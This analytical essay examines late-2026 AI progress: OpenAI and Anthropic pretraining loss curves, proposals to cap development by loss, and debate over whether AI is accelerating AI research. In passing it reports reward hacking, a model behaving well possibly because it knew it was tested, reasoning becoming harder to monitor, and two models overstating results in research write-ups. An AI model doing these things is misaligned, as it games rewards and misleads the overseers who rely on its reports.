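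A fixed sample also favours models trained on similar text, so Patel and Han compared data collections by benchmark scores instead of loss. Toby Ord had a related worry about OpenAI's chart, because recent models train on more code and could get better at predicting code without improving as much at anything else.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured open-weight models' loss on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data. The three measurements agreed closely, which makes it less likely that a focus on code explains OpenAI's results. However, OpenAI's training data may have changed more than the open-weight developers' did, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small.

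### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on 22 November 2026. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, which means it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 47%, compared with 40% for GPT-4. An unreleased model from November reached 0.732, or 48%.

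Nearly all of the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-4 is recent. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, though OpenAI released it almost three years later. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Loss started falling again with GPT-5.3, in February 2026.

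Pachocki wants developers to use loss to control the pace of AI development. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Loss suits this purpose in some ways, because it summarises broad ability in one number, doesn't reach a maximum as quickly as benchmark scores do, and is known before reinforcement learning starts.

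Pachocki also hopes to use loss as a warning of new capabilities. He reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. But a loss figure doesn't show what the new capabilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

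### Seven times faster, or two years late?

Two days after OpenAI's publication, Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two connected lines to the released models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speedup is about 4 to 10 times, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If the new rate continued, OpenAI's loss would fall from its unreleased model's 0.732 to 0.70 after two and a half months and to 0.68 after four months.

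In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw thinks OpenAI's recent history explains most of the bend and criticises METR for not discussing it. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 it solved the problem and applied all of that research at once. It then made several larger runs in quick succession, using computing power it couldn't use before. gw thinks five or six months separated the first of these models from the one behind GPT-6.2 Astra, which is long enough for a very large run, since outsiders estimate that one takes three or four months.

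OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has similarly described GPT-5.5 as the result of two years of research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The account also fits OpenAI's focus on post-training for GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to follow that model with a GPT-6 that used more training compute than GPT-4.5. Part of the fall in loss may therefore come from larger training runs.

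GPT-4.5 complicates this explanation, because OpenAI did complete that very large run and got a loss of 0.876. More than a year later, GPT-5.5 scored about the same. The lowest loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by about 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. By this measure, the decline became four times as fast, not seven. A delay can produce a speedup of either size, but can't sustain it indefinitely. If gw is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog, and the unreleased model suggests that this slowdown had not begun by November.

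### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses, going back to the first Claude. 机器之心 gives the figures, along with AECI scores:

| Model | Date | Loss on the company's own code | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
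| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | about 161 (read from an earlier chart) |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic, unreleased | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
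| Anthropic, unreleased | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, unreleased | November 2026 | 0.732 | – |

The AECI slightly favours Anthropic, which tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

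The loss of Anthropic's released models fell by an average of 0.021 a year from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. This hardly supports 机器之心's description of a steep drop in 2026. The unreleased models improved faster, at about 0.05 a year, but there are only three of them and they cover about three months. Joining the two series would exaggerate the change, because Anthropic had an internal model at 0.238 in August, three months before it released one at about that level.

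The two companies' losses are on different scales, but percentage changes allow a rough comparison. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, the loss of OpenAI's released models fell by 16% (from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra) and that of Anthropic's by 15% (from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2). For the newest unreleased models, the fall is 19% at both companies. Anthropic's loss fell earlier. By April 2026 it was 10% below its 2024 level, while the loss of GPT-5.5, released that month, was only about 3% below that of GPT-4o.

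This pattern favours gw's explanation. If a new discovery or AI assistance had suddenly made pretraining research several times faster across the industry, Anthropic's released models should show a similar bend. It seems more likely that OpenAI fell behind on pretraining and then quickly caught up. The comparison is rough, because a 10% fall in loss on one codebase may not represent the same improvement as a 10% fall on another.

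### Why Kaplan opposes a limit based on loss alone

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objects to using it as the only limit, because a developer could easily make its loss look worse without making its final model worse, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, however capable it was.

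A cap could also push developers towards small pretrained models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways. Kaplan reports that Anthropic's larger models behaved better in automated alignment audits. On a scale where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67.

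Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may explain its good behavior. Kaplan accepts that better pretraining has a safety drawback. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

### How much of the gain came from pretraining?

Kaplan also objects that loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning. For example, o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss. A loss limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

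Twice, an Anthropic model scored higher than an earlier one with the same pretraining loss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Fable 5 scored about nine points more than Mythos Preview. The second pair probably shares a pretrained model. A commenter on Lifland's post concluded the same about Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. So part of the fast progress after April 2026, which an earlier jump in model size couldn't explain, came from changes made after pretraining.

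These cases allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from lower loss. From mid-2024 to November 2026, each company's released models gained about 49 AECI points. At OpenAI, 22 of those points (45%) came with almost no change in loss, as did about 19 (39%) at Anthropic. Post-training presumably also kept improving while loss was falling, so lower loss probably accounts for less than the remaining 55–60%.

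Ivanov's result for open-weight models is similar. He predicted the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from their release dates and the losses of their pretrained models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The record score for open-weight models rose by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace (95% interval 35–75%) didn't depend on lower loss. On these figures, progress would slow by at most half if loss stopped falling. Ivanov doesn't know whether this applies to closed models, and developers might improve post-training faster if they could no longer lower loss.

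None of these calculations fully separates the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning works better on a well-pretrained model and some of the gain depends on both.

OpenAI's recent scores are harder to explain because they have risen at a steady pace, though one might expect capability to have sped up if loss has been falling several times faster since February 2026. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro that December, about 15 points a year. It then rose at about the same rate to GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September 2026.

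The sudden fall in loss may be partly an artefact, or OpenAI may not yet have turned it into better scores. But it could also have replaced dwindling gains from reinforcement learning, which would explain why OpenAI's progress didn't slow when the cheap tenfold increases in reinforcement-learning compute should have ended. If so, pretraining contributed little to the acceleration of 2024 but a good deal to sustaining the faster pace in 2026.

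### Larger runs or better methods?

Loss can fall because of more compute as well as better algorithms. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. This would help separate the two causes, but neither company has published such a chart.

Kaplan writes that recent algorithmic progress has been so fast that it has dominated the growth in capability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any training run, although it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. Anthropic has a stake in Kaplan's argument because it has campaigned since June 2026 to lower that threshold to 10²⁵.

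A rough calculation gives partial support. Qiu and colleagues' experiments with optimizers suggest that lowering loss by 2% can take about 40% more compute. The 15% fall from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2 equals about eight such reductions, which would take about 15 times the compute (1.4⁸). Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Fable 5.2 is among the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, its compute grew by at most 3.7×, and better methods and data account for the remaining factor of at least four, or about 1.8× a year.

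That would divide the improvement roughly equally between compute and algorithms, though algorithms would account for more if Fable 5.2 used much less than the limit. The exchange rate comes from much smaller models and different text, so the factor of four could easily be several times too high or too low. A factor of four is also no more than the historical rate of progress in pretraining, slightly less than 3× a year, would produce. Anthropic's losses are therefore consistent with continued progress in pretraining methods, but they don't show that it has sped up.

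## Is AI itself now speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's capability scores have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. One possible cause is that its own models now do enough of the research to speed it up. METR investigated this and judged it the main cause, but most of the evidence behind that judgement is secret. Outsiders have therefore tried to check it against public information, including how much code Anthropic's staff write, how much the company spends on computing, and how fast its rivals are improving.

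### What METR could see

METR worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave it metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and internal analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's staff, according to METR's report, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

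Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most of its employees. These dates matter because a model can help build its successor for months before its public release, and some models are never released. When METR published its report in early November, the scores of the released models alone could still be explained more simply, by a single jump at Mythos Preview with little change in pace otherwise. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

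### How much faster?

Since October 2025, the AECI has risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate (METR's interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8). This means Anthropic's models made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

According to Lorica, the speedup falls to 1.4× when METR includes models from other developers. This is probably because OpenAI's progress had already sped up in 2024, which makes the earlier trend steeper. So the doubling describes Anthropic's progress, and the industry as a whole has sped up much less.

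METR gives two reasons why even the Anthropic figure could be too high. The benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. The scores may also understate how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was.

Anthropic's estimates rose during the year. In April, it said that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the pace of its progress. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the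 leading indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The AECI's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the company's speedup is above or below two.

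### Why METR credits AI

METR first ruled out training compute. Training compute had been growing quickly for years, and that growth was already part of the old trend, so it would have had to grow even faster to speed up progress. Based on Anthropic's internal records, METR is confident that this did not cause the acceleration.

A one-time jump is still possible. dprkay suggests that Mythos Preview might have been on the long-run trend for training compute, while the smaller Opus 4.7 was well below it. If so, compute could explain some of the difference between individual models even though its overall growth had not sped up.

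If compute didn't cause the faster pace, Anthropic must have been improving its methods and data faster. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes were probably more important in late 2025. On the central estimate, the pace rose from 1 to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that 0.9 increase, it would have raised the pace to about 1.7 by itself.

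Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Members of the METR team disagreed with each other on some points, as did the people they interviewed. Of the eleven researchers dprkay counted as quoted in the report, one called hiring the biggest factor and another put it among the top two. A third favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

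METR saw far more than any of its critics did, so its guess about the cause deserves some weight. But that guess is much less certain than the finding that scores rose faster.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speedup of labour

If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

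Her first step follows the logic of the earlier worked example. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to do all of the speeding up. Let *a* be the share of the original growth that came from better algorithms, measured on a log scale. For the overall pace to double, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor *x* such that

(1 − a) + a × x = 2, so x = 1 + 1/a

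*x* is 3 if algorithms supplied half of the original growth, and 2.5 if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra puts the factor at about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2–3 because the overall speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step goes from algorithms to the people who find them. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and R&D compute matter about equally:

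pace of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × R&D compute^0.5

If R&D compute stays on its old trend, labour has to speed up by the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress. A 2× to 3× speedup in algorithmic progress would therefore require labour to speed up by 4× to 9×.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and growing compute used to make up for this. But at double the pace, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI would have to speed up labour by about 10×.

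| Quantity | Speedup needed |
|---|---|
| Overall progress in capabilities | 2× |
| Progress in algorithms | 2–3× |
| Research labour, at first | 4–9× |
| Research labour, after several months at the faster pace | About 10× |

A tenfold speedup here means more than giving every researcher nine assistants, since a team of ten rarely does ten times as much work as one person. Cotra compares it to researchers reading, thinking and writing ten times faster, as if they had ten days for every day that passes outside. She notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12× from internal models, which fits her figure surprisingly well.

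The 10× estimate is sensitive to her assumptions, as she says. If AI caused only 80% of the speedup, METR's figure, and algorithms supplied half of the original growth, labour would have had to speed up about sixfold at first. If R&D compute also grew faster than before, labour would need to speed up by less. The calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling, so it can't be evidence that AI did. Critics can still test the estimate, because a labour speedup that large should show up in researchers' output.

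### What does eight times as much code imply?

Code is one public measure of output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research the increase in code represents, though he stresses that this is his own view and that others at METR disagree.

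Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that research output is

output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If AI helps only with code, then eight times the code gives √8 ≈ 2.8 times the output.

The formula implies that coding and other work can partly replace each other. Kwa tried more general versions, in which they replace each other more or less easily, and the estimate stayed between about 2.75 and 2.91. It changes little because researchers can shift their time between the two. If other work is hard to replace, researchers would spend little time coding, so producing eight times as much code would require AI to make each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. That would free a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and each hour would need to be only about four times as productive.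 Research output would be similar in both cases.

He then converts the speedup of researchers into a speedup of research, using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute an exponent of 0.45. With compute unchanged, 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77. The same two formulas can be applied to Anthropic's figures for earlier quarters:

| Quarter | Code per contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | Speedup of researchers | Speedup of research, with compute unchanged |
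|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Q2 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |

The small effect in late 2025 fits METR's view that other causes mattered more then. Even the second-quarter figure is well below what Cotra's calculation requires. If algorithms account for half of overall progress, making research 1.8 times as fast raises the overall pace by about 40%, not 100%. In Kwa's simple model, a fourfold speedup of researchers would take 16 times as much code, and a tenfold speedup would take 100 times as much.

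AI may have closed part of that gap since then. Code output was still growing quickly in June, and Kwa's extrapolation put it above ten times the old level by the end of that month. AI also helps with work other than coding, and if it made all of that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.8× to 3.2×.

There are also reasons to think 2.8× is too high. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the increase at Anthropic is in the middle of that range, and AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimated speedup falls to about 1.8–2.1×. Researchers may also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa gives the example of a colleague's tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project. His central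 estimate is about 2.5×.

A reader of Kwa's post raised a more basic objection. In the reader's experience, AI made it easier to test product ideas, but people had good ideas about as often as before. If AI research is similar, the amount of code could rise eightfold with little effect on the rate of discovery.

### Can researchers judge their own speedup?

Anthropic's staff reported 12×, which is much higher than any estimate from Kwa's method. In March 2026, the median respondent to a company survey said AI had raised output fourfold. Such answers are hard to interpret because people have been badly wrong before about how much AI raises output.

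In early 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly determined which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) later repeated the experiment with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first study and 4% less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero effect.

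| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results probably understate the benefit. Some developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so the experiment tended to lose the people and tasks that AI would help most. This problem has since become so severe that METR could not run another controlled trial.

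Nobody has run a comparable trial inside a leading laboratory. Anthropic's staff have much stronger models and more practice with them than those developers had, so the old slowdown is weak evidence of how fast they work now. But the slowdown is still a good reason not to treat the match between Cotra's 10× and the staff's 12× as confirmation. A May review by METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

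### Did Anthropic get its reasoning speedup late?

Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have accelerated simply because it got the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did. This explanation doesn't involve AI doing research.

This fits the timing, since the acceleration began around October 2025, when AI was adding much less to Anthropic's code than it does now. A new model's help should also take a while to show up in scores, because researchers need time to learn how to use it and training the next model takes months. dprkay points out that Mythos Preview came too late to have started the acceleration, so if AI caused it, it must have begun with something like Opus 4.5.

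The size of the acceleration is also consistent with this. On the AECI, OpenAI's best score rose 22 points in the eleven months from GPT-4o to o3. That is 24 points a year, close to Anthropic's recent rate of 29.

OpenAI's progress slowed after that first burst. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, its models gained about 17 points a year on the same index. If Anthropic is repeating OpenAI's experience, its progress should slow in the same way, but it hadn't slowed a year after the break. The scores of its unreleased models rose from 175.8 in August to 186.3 in November.

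METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making the total grow faster. METR saw metrics for both stages, so it could probably have noticed a large shift, but it could not publish those metrics.

Both explanations could be right at different times. A late gain from reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration, with AI's help becoming more important as that gain ran out. dprkay's reading of the scores is close to this. He thinks Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and is about twice the old one now. The scores of the next few Anthropic models will be a good test, because a return to around 17 points a year would favour nostalgebraist's explanation.

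### Did R&D compute do much of the work?

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that accounting for experiment compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

He uses Greenblatt's formula:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

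If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, so each extra chip for experiments is worth more to the company. With this formula and a constant price for compute, the company profits most by raising R&D compute by the same factor K. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a log scale, 55% of that speedup comes from the more productive researchers and 45% from the extra compute.

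Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 0.55 × 80 = 44% of the acceleration to more productive researchers, 36% to R&D compute, and the remaining 20% to other causes. These figures and his answers to objections appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by an AI model.

Some of the interviews in METR's report support him. One Anthropic researcher said the team was now limited by ideas and compute rather than code, and others described trying many more experiments at once. METR foresaw no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next year. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep buying more compute.

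His argument would also explain why Kwa's estimate is so much lower than Cotra's. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers must be 7.4 times as productive to triple the speed of algorithmic progress if R&D compute stays on its old trend. If R&D compute rises in proportion, they need to be only three times as productive, which is close to Kwa's 2.8×.

One objection is that the price of extra compute isn't constant, because Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers. If each extra chip costs more than the last, the company will add less R&D compute, and AI's share of the credit will be larger. But Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of R&D compute. If researchers and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes, AI's share stays below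 75% even with a fourfold rise.

Anthropic might also have been slow to change how it divides up its compute. But for AI to account for the full 80%, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because dividing up compute is one of the most important decisions a laboratory makes. METR's figure could also be right if labour's exponent were about 0.9 and compute's only 0.1. But companies spend more on R&D compute than on research staff, which suggests that labour's exponent is, if anything, below 0.55.

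These answers all concern what Anthropic should have done, and the published spending figures aren't enough to show whether it did. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing 3× a year. But Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving customers, and its spending was already growing 4× a year, so growth at that rate only continues the old trend. For Tadepalli to be right, Anthropic's R&D compute must have grown much faster than before, to perhaps three times what it would otherwise have been.

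Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee that work, and how the company allocates compute. It includes a snapshot of all three. A series going back to early 2025 would be much more useful, because the argument depends on how R&D compute changed.

The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had produced more ideas to test, then AI caused both the extra ideas and the extra compute, and METR's 80% could be right. Tadepalli instead asks how much faster research would have become if AI had helped just as much but R&D compute had stayed on its old trend, and his estimate is 44%. His question matters more for regulation because, if he is right, limiting R&D compute would slow progress considerably even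 if AI kept making researchers more productive.

### Are OpenAI and Google speeding up too?

If AI tools now double the pace of research, other leading laboratories should benefit too, since their models are similarly strong. OpenAI uses its models heavily. dprkay reads a company graph as showing that the researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of AI output a day in mid-August 2026, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, spending could double only a few more times before OpenAI could no longer afford it.

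Spending of this kind measures how much researchers use AI, but not how much they gain from it. OpenAI's capability scores rose at a steady pace from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, without the speedup seen in Anthropic's. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, but a backlog of research from earlier years could explain that.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up the company's progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. He may have been describing newer developments, but he gave no measurement to compare with the October report.

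Of the three companies, only Anthropic shows a clear acceleration in its scores since late 2025. Anthropic may use AI better than its rivals do, or something specific to Anthropic, such as late gains from reinforcement learning, may explain part of the difference. AI could also be speeding up research at OpenAI and Google even if their trends look steady, because the help may only offset a slowdown elsewhere, for example from ideas getting harder to find.

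### Can models invent training methods?

Researchers can also test models directly on research tasks. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), two models with thousands of dollars to spend on experiments tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

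Models do better when someone else has set the question. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had models choose experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The same saving across all of a laboratory's research would be like having 2.3 times as much R&D compute, which in Greenblatt's formula would make algorithmic progress about 1.45 times as fast (2.3^0.45). Anthropic's own researchers may choose experiments better than the recruited experts did, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

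This difference matches what happened in the NanoGPT speedrun, where agents set records by adapting known ideas. AI could speed up research this way without inventing much. If people supply the main ideas and AI quickly writes the code, chooses the tests and checks the results, each idea takes less time to try. This help would eventually run into the limits that Kwa's reader described, once testing was easy and the main constraint was a lack of good ideas.

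Anthropic has an internal test of whether a model could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for its successor Mythos 5, and 62.8% for an unreleased model Anthropic calls Model 2. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview despite being more capable in general, which suggests that scores on the test don't simply rise with general capability.

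METR came to a similar view, that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon, and METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent progress from speeding up further over the next year.
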